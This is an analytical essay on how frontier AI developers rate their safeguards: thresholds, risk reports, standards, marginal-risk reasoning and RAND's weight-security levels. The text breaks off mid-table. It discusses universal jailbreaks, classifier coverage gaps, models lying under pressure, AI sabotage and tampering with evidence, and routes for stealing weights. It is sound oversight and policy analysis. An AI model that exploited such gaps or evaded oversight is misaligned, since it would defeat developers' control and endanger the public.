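# How AI developers judge whether their safeguards are adequate for a model's capabilities

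## What a safeguard adequacy rating claims

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on what a malicious person could do with those models and what the company does to prevent it. These documents conclude with an adequacy rating, which is a judgment of whether a model's safeguards are enough given what the model can do. The company rates its own model, and usually has evidence that outsiders cannot see.

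Adequacy ratings come from frameworks, which are policies developers publish to link levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar ones.

### Thresholds and safeguards

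A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it used from May 2025, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic applied its baseline safeguards, called ASL-2, to models below this threshold and a stronger set, called ASL-3, to models that reached it. If its staff could not show that a model fell well short of the threshold, they had to treat the model as having crossed it.

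Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model: training that makes the model refuse, controls on who gets access, and classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Weight security protects the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. A developer needs both, because anyone who obtains the weights can run a private copy without classifiers and train away the refusals. Anthropic conceded in the 2025 policy that if a developer releases the weights, its deployment safeguards may never be able to pass a serious test.

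### From reports on a model to reports on a company

Until early 2026, Anthropic's staff began a review by asking whether a new or improved model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested in full. A model met that standard if it had a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. If it did, they ran the full tests. They then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model stayed below the threshold or, if they could not argue that, a Safeguards Report arguing that the ASL-3 measures worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision on both reports. They also had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

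Anthropic published a report on its first ASL-3 deployment safeguards in May 2025, as the ASL-3 safeguards took effect. It was still reporting on single models as late as 10 February 2026. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records a report from that day on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced the risk report, a periodic document on the risks of all its public models together, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish one every three to six months. In it, Anthropic has to describe:

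- the ways in which its models might contribute to a catastrophe
- the evidence on what each model can do
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains after those safeguards
- whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard

The last item is the adequacy rating. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final word on it.

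Anthropic publishes risk reports in addition to the system cards that accompany each new model. A system card mostly describes what the model can do and how it behaves. In a risk report, the company has to consider the model and its safeguards together and explain why it went ahead. Williams and Freund thought this a real gain in openness, since no other leading developer was doing it in a structured way. However, the rating is less closely tied to any one model. Anthropic may release a model a week after a risk report and not rate that model's safeguards in full for months, though it must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

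### A rating from February 2026

The first document in the new series, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, contains a rating on "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning agents that already exist. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models under ASL-3 safeguards and left Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and older, weaker models under ASL-2. The threshold was close to the 2025 one, but it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added a condition that the weapon could do catastrophic damage. Under the matching standard, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, whether by using the company's products or by stealing the weights.

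Anthropic judged that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, though it said it was highly uncertain about this. It also judged that Anthropic itself met the standard. It called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from such weapons "very low but not negligible", but revised that assessment to "low" in August after discovering a gap in its classifiers' coverage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

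The standard in the second half is a strong argument, and Anthropic claimed to have made "a sufficiently strong case". The company therefore both wrote the argument and judged whether it was strong enough. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty this creates, warning that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

### The five premises

A developer needs five premises to conclude from evidence that a model's safeguards are adequate. In these premises, C stands for a capability level and S for the standard of protection that goes with it.

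1. Capability: the model is at level C and no higher.
2. Standard: S is enough protection for a model at C.
3. Strength: the safeguards are as strong as S requires.
4. Coverage: the safeguards apply on every route to the model.
5. Duration: all of this stays true until the next review.

Anthropic did not lay out its February rating in this form, but it offered something under every heading.

Anthropic assessed capability with a controlled trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high and below the threshold of 2.8 times. Every plan still contained critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on the stronger Opus 4.6, which it placed under ASL-3 based on cheaper automated tests. It also gave reasons to distrust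 its own numbers: nobody knows how skilled a real attacker would be, experts disagree on how much hands-on know-how matters, and the test tasks are only substitutes for the dangerous ones.

None of this weakens the rating much, because "no higher" is the part of the capability premise that matters for safety. If a model turns out weaker than C, the developer has merely overprotected it. The evidence that Opus 4.6 is no higher than C comes from a different part of the February report, on novel weapons. Experts with doctorates used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the higher level. The margin is comfortable, but it comes from one test, and Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for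 novel weapons.

A framework does not settle the standard premise, although it can seem to, which makes the premise easy to overlook. ASL-3, for example, deliberately excludes some attackers: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to the systems that hold the weights. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic justified excluding the state programmes and the ten or so groups by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to their ability to do harm. The standard premise therefore depends on the capability premise, because this justification fails once a model can meaningfully help a state programme.

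ASL-3 also depends on a guess about how attackers work. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many questions in a dangerous field, and much less about tricks that work briefly or leave the model confused. Anthropic did not claim to know whether a single long session could produce a usable plan, but wrote that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if one could.

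As evidence of its safeguards' strength, Anthropic cited a programme that pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had attracted more than 100 active participants a month. The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but hackers and testers had found others in private. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest of these, though more slowly than it had hoped.

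Coverage had the least support. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that the classifiers block the same things everywhere. Its inventory of models also lists Microsoft's Azure, but Anthropic did not name Azure among the platforms it tests. Some customers have permission to use the models without classifiers, including one life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic relies on vetting for these users instead. On duration, Anthropic listed the assumptions it would keep monitoring, including those about the price of jailbreaks on black markets and leaks of exempt customers' credentials.

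### How a rating fails

An invented example shows why the rating needs all five premises. A company called Tern has a model that can coach a chemistry student through making a known poison but cannot design a new one. Tern's framework classes this as level C. The matching standard, S, requires a classifier that no amateur can evade for more than two days in a row and weight security that stops criminal gangs. Tern pays testers to attack the classifier for six weeks, and none evades it for more than a day at a time. Another team tries to steal the weights and fails. Tern rates its safeguards adequate and schedules the next review in six months.

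The rating fails if any one of its five premises is false, even if the other four hold. Tern's staff may have tested the model without a web search tool, when with one it can design new poisons, which call for stronger protection than S. The student may need only an afternoon of coaching, so a classifier could meet S and still let the whole recipe out. The testers may all have written in English, while the same questions get through for weeks in Tagalog. Tern may have forgotten an old phone app that reaches the model without passing through the classifier. Or the rating may have been right when Tern signed it, but in the third month somebody posts a reliable way around the classifier that takes Tern three weeks to fix. Six weeks of honest testing would not have caught any of these problems.

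Small doubts also add up. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each premise. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, about 77%. They are probably not independent, as the case of the state thieves suggests, but the arithmetic still sets limits. The chance is 75% if no two premises ever fail together, 95% if they only ever fail all at once, and otherwise somewhere in between. (This is not the same as a 5% to 25% chance of catastrophe. For that, an attacker also has to find the gap, get hold of materials and succeed.)

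### Evidenced, comparable, auditable

Outsiders can rarely check the five premises themselves, but three tests can help them identify what sort of claim the developer has made.

A rating is evidenced if it rests on a test that could have gone against it. The payments to hackers meet this standard because a participant might have found a jailbreak that Anthropic could not fix. The bioweapons planning trial also meets it because it had a threshold. The part of the February rating that deals with theft has much weaker support. In the appendix on weight security, Anthropic listed ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network. These controls may be excellent, but the appendix reports no results from a break-in attempt, which could have shown them to fail. A single rating can therefore have evidence for one premise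 and only assert another.

Two companies' ratings are comparable if they use the same scale. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own grade, and nobody can tell from the label whether it is stricter or laxer than a rival's. A shared scale exists for weight security, the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, and Anthropic refers to the fourth level in its recommendations for more dangerous models. Companies that claim the same level on a shared scale are making the same claim, though they could both be wrong.

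A rating is auditable if an outsider with the records could reach a different verdict. That requires access to the records and a claim definite enough to disagree with. The public version of the February rating does not give enough access. Citing public safety, Anthropic redacted an entire subsection on its safeguards and one of the eight routes by which it thought an attacker might get help. There are good reasons not to publish such details, but without them ordinary readers have to take the company's word. Williams and Freund made the same complaint about the new reporting system as a whole, in which Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

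An outsider who does get the records can disagree with the developer's rating. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, unpublished material on another section of the February report, where the company had rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This was a judgment about the report's argument, and the risk could still be very low.

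## What company frameworks count as sufficient

What a developer has to show, and how outsiders can tell whether it has fallen short, depends on how its framework words the standard. METR could find Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate because Anthropic had promised to make a case. A company that had promised a fixed list of security measures, or a maximum failure rate, would have had to show outsiders something else.

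Most standards take the form of a list of controls, an outcome, a judgment or an argument. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also tried a numerical pass mark but later dropped it.

### Four forms of standard

A list of controls is the easiest standard to check because an auditor can see which items are missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists practices the company will require for weight security, such as multi-factor authentication and outside audits. But a company can implement every control on its list and still fail to stop an attacker that the list's writers did not anticipate. Anthropic based its earliest policies on such lists but dropped them for future models because, it said, they were "overly rigid".

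In October 2024, Anthropic began judging its safeguards by outcomes. Its ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" to misuse the dangerous ability, but let the company choose how to meet that requirement. Models open to the general public had to survive intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. For staff and sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring were enough. Under a standard based on outcomes, a successful attack counts against the safeguards however many controls the company has in place. The weak point of Anthropic's standard was that it put no number on "persistent", whereas the invented company Tern's standard specified two days in a row.

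OpenAI relies on judgment to decide whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. It will not deploy a model with what it calls High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, a model has High capability if it meaningfully helps novices trying to create known threats. OpenAI's staff write a report listing each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then says whether it is confident in the safeguards or wants more tests or more safeguards.

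OpenAI suggests three claims that could support a finding that safeguards are sufficient: malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people have access. It gives long tables of safeguards and tests for each claim but says they are not a definitive checklist. It does not say how small the risk must be. Staff set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which seems similar to a pass mark, but OpenAI gives no values in the framework.

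Google and Anthropic ask for an argument that the safeguards are adequate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two grades of threshold, for significant harm and severe harm. Google's staff assess the remaining risk at both, and at the higher grade they add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the planned use. Google accepts the safeguards if the evidence suggests that they reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". This is still a judgment much like OpenAI's, but a safety case has to set out the steps behind it, so a reviewer can challenge a specific step.

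Since February 2026, Anthropic's standard has been "a strong argument", and who that argument must cover depends on the threshold. For existing chemical and biological weapons, it must cover individuals and small teams. For novel weapons, the people it covers must include well-resourced groups. For AI that automates research, they must include malicious insiders, up to and including the company's chief executive, and users backed by leading states. For this last threshold, Anthropic also wants developers to consider the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

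These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest, and it writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. For existing weapons, it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed under ASL-3. It also expects to meet the strong-argument standard but doesn't guarantee it. Its firm commitment is therefore to keep its protections from becoming weaker than they were in 2025, which is sufficient only if those protections were adequate.

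### xAI's pass marks

In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Anyone with the results could check a model against these thresholds, but it is less clear that meeting them means much. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 rewordings would have a better than even chance of getting at least one. This estimate is pessimistic because real attempts are not independent, and a filter that blocks a topic will probably block most rewordings of it. The honesty threshold is even stranger, because a model that lies under pressure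 49% of the time would meet it.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum post about an earlier version of the framework with the same marks, called them "near-meaningless" and said that meeting them would be little evidence of safety. The critic also found that xAI applied the marks less strictly than it had written them. xAI had not said whether it met the 1 in 20 mark, and it played down one model's MASK results by arguing that people would mainly use the model for coding, although the framework had no exception for coding models.

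xAI's current framework dates from 30 June 2026 and has no pass marks. xAI (2026) will release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". That leaves none of the four companies with a published pass mark for its safeguards.

### Who makes the decision

In each company, the people who apply the standard work for the company that wants to release the model.

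| Company | Operative words | Final decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "a strong argument" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks |
| OpenAI | "sufficiently minimize" | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | A committee of the board can get a decision reversed |
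| Google | "an acceptable level" | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| xAI | "determined to be acceptable" | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of a risk report. Since April 2026, it has also had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail, and its description shows that the Safety Advisory Group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can accept or reject its advice, and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". But outsiders can at least tell who is responsible for a decision at OpenAI. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and xAI appoints "risk owners", but neither company identifies who gives final approval.

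### Why Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, although the model's ratio of 2.53 in the bioweapons planning trial was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

Anthropic could keep a model on ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, and a result nine-tenths of the way to the threshold is a poor basis for that claim. Scores from a two-day planning exercise are also noisy, and a slightly different set of volunteers might have scored above it. Anthropic therefore applied the stronger safeguards without having concluded that Opus 4 needed them.

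OpenAI follows a similar rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they were. It also explains why the tests often leave doubt. Some tests use an easier version of a task, so a model that fails will not manage the hard version, but a high score does not show that it can.

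Under this rule, a model may have ASL-3 safeguards simply because the developer could not show that weaker ones were enough. Two models can therefore have the same rating when one is clearly dangerous and the other is just hard to test. This makes the rating less informative about a model's abilities, but it is a good tradeoff for safety because the mistake it allows is protecting a model more than necessary.

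The trade-off gets worse at higher capability levels. A developer that moves a model up a level because of doubt must then rule out the next threshold too, and Anthropic's policy required a follow-up assessment to do this. Eventually the developer reaches a level for which it has no safeguards ready. OpenAI's next level after High is Critical, where its rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. If OpenAI gave doubt the same weight at Critical as it does at High, an inconclusive test could stop the company's work, which would give its staff a strong reason to find the test conclusive.

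Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not treat this doubt as a crossing. Instead, it published the report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what a crossing would have required it to cover. I think most readers would agree that this was sensible, but with Opus 4, Anthropic had treated doubt as a crossing.

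### A threshold that changed as models approached it

The threshold for automated AI research is also the one Anthropic has reworded most. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic defined it as AI being able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

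The choice matters because researchers who work twice as fast with the same number of chips will probably not produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Anthropic wrote on its website that the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, meant to bring it closer to the original intent.

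Anthropic narrowed the threshold again on 8 July, so that it now requires overall progress to speed up. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI assistance kept it at the old pace, this would not count, even though AI had doubled the speed of research compared with a world without it. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

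Both changes made the threshold harder to reach than a reader of the February text might have assumed, and they came as Anthropic was getting close to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August risk report, and that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

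Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, which the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's direction.

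The November filing is decent evidence that Anthropic did not reword the threshold in July to avoid meeting it, since a company doing that would be unlikely to declare the threshold met four months later based on a forecast. The filing does not help outsiders compare one risk report with the next, because "not crossed" means something different under the February and July wordings. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by rating its models under both the old and new wordings whenever it makes a change.

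Crossing the threshold also has less definite consequences than under the older policy. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than its paid outside hackers do. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The policy had stated since April that Anthropic could pause even when not required to. The July version was still in force on 2 December.

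### When a competitor is less careful

A standard can also loosen without anyone rewording it if the developer measures its model against what others have released. The developer is then judging marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the danger other models already pose. Absolute risk, by contrast, is the harm to expect from the model once its safeguards are in place.

The risk that one company adds can be much smaller than the total risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one poorly guarded model creates a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. A second company then releases an equally capable and equally poorly guarded model. The first model already served most attackers, so the total rises only to 2.2%. The second company can truthfully say that it added 0.2 percentage points. The first company can now say the same, because if it withdrew its model,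 attackers would switch to the other one and the total would fall only to 2%. Together the two companies account for 0.4 points of the total, which leaves 1.8 points that neither company counts as its own.

Three of the four companies allow this kind of reasoning, but on quite different terms. One routine factor in Google's assessments is whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model likely to be low. It applies similar reasoning to the security of model weights.

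OpenAI also has its advisory group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, but it sets conditions on lowering its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but safeguards could still weaken across companies, because a third company could apply the same rule to OpenAI's lowered safeguards. Each company could stay slightly above the worst performer while all of them moved down towards its level.

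Anthropic changed its position most. In 2025, it committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" regardless of what other developers did. It abandoned this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic must now acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. If it proceeds partly because its model would add little to an already high industry-wide risk, it must also publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

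Anthropic also commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can. The policy leaves Anthropic free to decide in the likely case, where some competitors are close and at least one is careless. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

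There is a reasonable argument for judging safeguards by marginal risk, which is the danger a developer adds to what already exists. If dangerous help is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards will inconvenience honest users and prevent little. But under this standard, "adequate" can mean either that the danger is low or that the danger is high and the developer adds little to it. Anthropic's disclosure rules let readers tell which it means, while Google has no comparable rule for informing the public.

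The capability thresholds are less prone to this drift because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. A competitor's release therefore cannot make a model look less capable by these measures, though it can change how much protection the developer thinks that capability needs.

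### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

It can be unclear what a standard requires even when its wording has not changed. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI answered that the requirement, which is set out in one row of a table, did not apply to the model.

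For models with High capability in cybersecurity, the table's safeguards column lists an unconditional requirement: OpenAI must have protection against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully, with no malicious user involved) before large-scale use inside the company. In the neighbouring column, OpenAI explains the risk that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. But there it describes this risk as arising in conjunction with a "Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

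On the strict reading, every model that is High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards. On the narrow reading, a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, because the risk they address arises only when a model has both. The column heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives the narrow reading some support, as does OpenAI's general method of identifying how a harm could come about and then choosing safeguards against it.

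An appendix to the same framework supports the strict reading. In it, OpenAI lists the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, and one of them is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it is odd to treat it also as a reason the requirement does not apply. The two readings may lead to the same safeguards in practice, but only the strict one requires OpenAI to write down its evidence that the model lacks autonomy and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group as part of the case for its safeguards.

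The wording is loose enough that both sides could have been arguing in good faith. However, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under the framework, so the company's reading prevails unless a court or regulator intervenes. Anthropic has the same arrangement but makes it more explicit by putting its Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of judgment calls about what the policy means.

### Fixed and flexible standards

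The companies' best case for flexible standards comes from Anthropic's first year with fixed ones. Its 2023 policy required, among other things, tests every three months and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It also found that staff trying to meet the three-month deadline ran tests often when they could have been improving them, and that nobody knew how to predict the right size of buffer. Google similarly says it cannot always choose safeguards for models that do not exist yet.

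These are good reasons to think the original rules were wrong. Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by extending the interval to six months and dropping the fixed buffer. But the public knows about these lapses only because the rules were specific enough to break. A developer that only has to make a strong argument can fall short just as badly without anyone, including its own staff, being able to say which requirement it missed. Fixed rules also bind a company when it would most like to reinterpret them, because its model is finished and a competitor is about to launch.

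xAI's pass marks are the obvious reply to anyone who thinks that numbers solve this. A number that does not track harm gives a company something to pass and tells the public very little. The disagreement comes down to whether anyone can choose numbers that do track it, and the answer differs between the premises. Nobody can yet say what rate of successful jailbreaks would keep the risk of a biological attack acceptably low, so the standard premise will have to rest on argument for now. The strength of a particular safeguard is much easier to measure, and a developer can decide before testing what result would count as failure.

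Anthropic set and published a capability threshold of 2.8 for its planning trial. The threshold did not settle the decision on Opus 4, but because it was public, outsiders could see that Anthropic had departed from it in the cautious direction. If OpenAI published its efficacy thresholds, outsiders could compare its safeguard decisions with them too.

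## RAND's security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the shared scale for weight security. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker it should stop. A company that puts its weights at SL3, for example, is claiming that its security should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

The report covers only the theft of weights, for two reasons. First, weights are valuable to thieves. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone with a stolen copy of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. Second, weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because a leading model takes up terabytes of storage, whereas an engineer can memorize its design.

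To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into classes, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and assigned defences to levels based largely on those estimates.

### Five classes of attacker

The classes, called operational capacities, are defined by the people, time and money behind an attack. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

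| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
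| OC4: standard operations by leading states and similar institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of these | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | All of the above, plus access developed over decades |

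These classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. An attack by a skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when the group doesn't care much about the target. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The class a developer faces therefore depends partly on how badly an attacker wants its model. If a new model becomes important enough, an intelligence agency could move from OC4 to OC5 and spend up to 100 times as much, while the developer's defences stay the same.

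OC3 is an awkward class because it combines gangs, which have skills and tools but no access, with insiders such as disgruntled researchers, who have access but much less skill and fewer tools. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. Its recommendations for SL3 include both sets of defences, so a company that can keep out gangs but can't stop its own staff has only partly met them.

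### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Another covers attacks particular to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four cover:

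- reaching disconnected networks, tapping communications or reading the signals that hardware gives off
- getting into buildings, by anything from evading door controls to a military takeover
- tampering with what suppliers provide
- working on people, through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired

The researchers listed an attack vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said there had been secret cases. Many of the real cases are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out.

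The experts then scored each vector for each class of attacker from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Each score describes one operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

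A defence against an attack vector belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. By that rule, 10 of the 38 vectors matter at SL1, 15 at SL2, 29 at SL3, 37 at SL4 and all 38 at SL5. The biggest increase is at SL3, which adds vectors including bribery, extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access. SL4 adds others, including armed break-ins and agents who apply for jobs. SL5 adds only military takeover, which the experts scored 2 for attackers at that level.

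RAND's cut-off is fairly generous to the defender. RAND treats an attack that scores 1 as infeasible, but an attack that works one time in six gets that score, and four independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. RAND does warn that the odds of success rise when many attackers try.

### The five levels and their benchmarks

Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Its benchmark lists the minimum measures that RAND estimates a system needs to stop them. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

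| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, access controls and logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central storage on dedicated devices, software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, elite outside testers, two independent layers of security |
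| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights in use, vetting of investors, repeated attempts to steal the weights as a test, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

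SL1 and SL2 are mostly good practice for any technology company. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that some attackers are already inside or know of flaws that nobody else does. The defender responds mainly by reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Researchers can still use the model, but only through software that runs it or answers questions about it without giving them a copy of the weights.

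At SL4, the defender no longer relies on software for the most critical protections and builds them into hardware. For example, hardware can limit how fast data leaves the storage system. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, the system can still send out about 17,000 words of answers a second, but a thief who had beaten every other defence would need 231 days to get all the weights out.

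The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each position makes sense for some companies. A popular service might need ten or even a hundred times the capacity, which would cut the time a thief needs to 23 days or just over two days, respectively.

### One weak route

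A developer can be excellent at most of this and still not reach the level it wants. Take Tern, the invented company whose standard required it to stop criminal gangs, and suppose that it now wants to claim SL4. These are the scores that RAND gives for three of the vectors it would have to deal with:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
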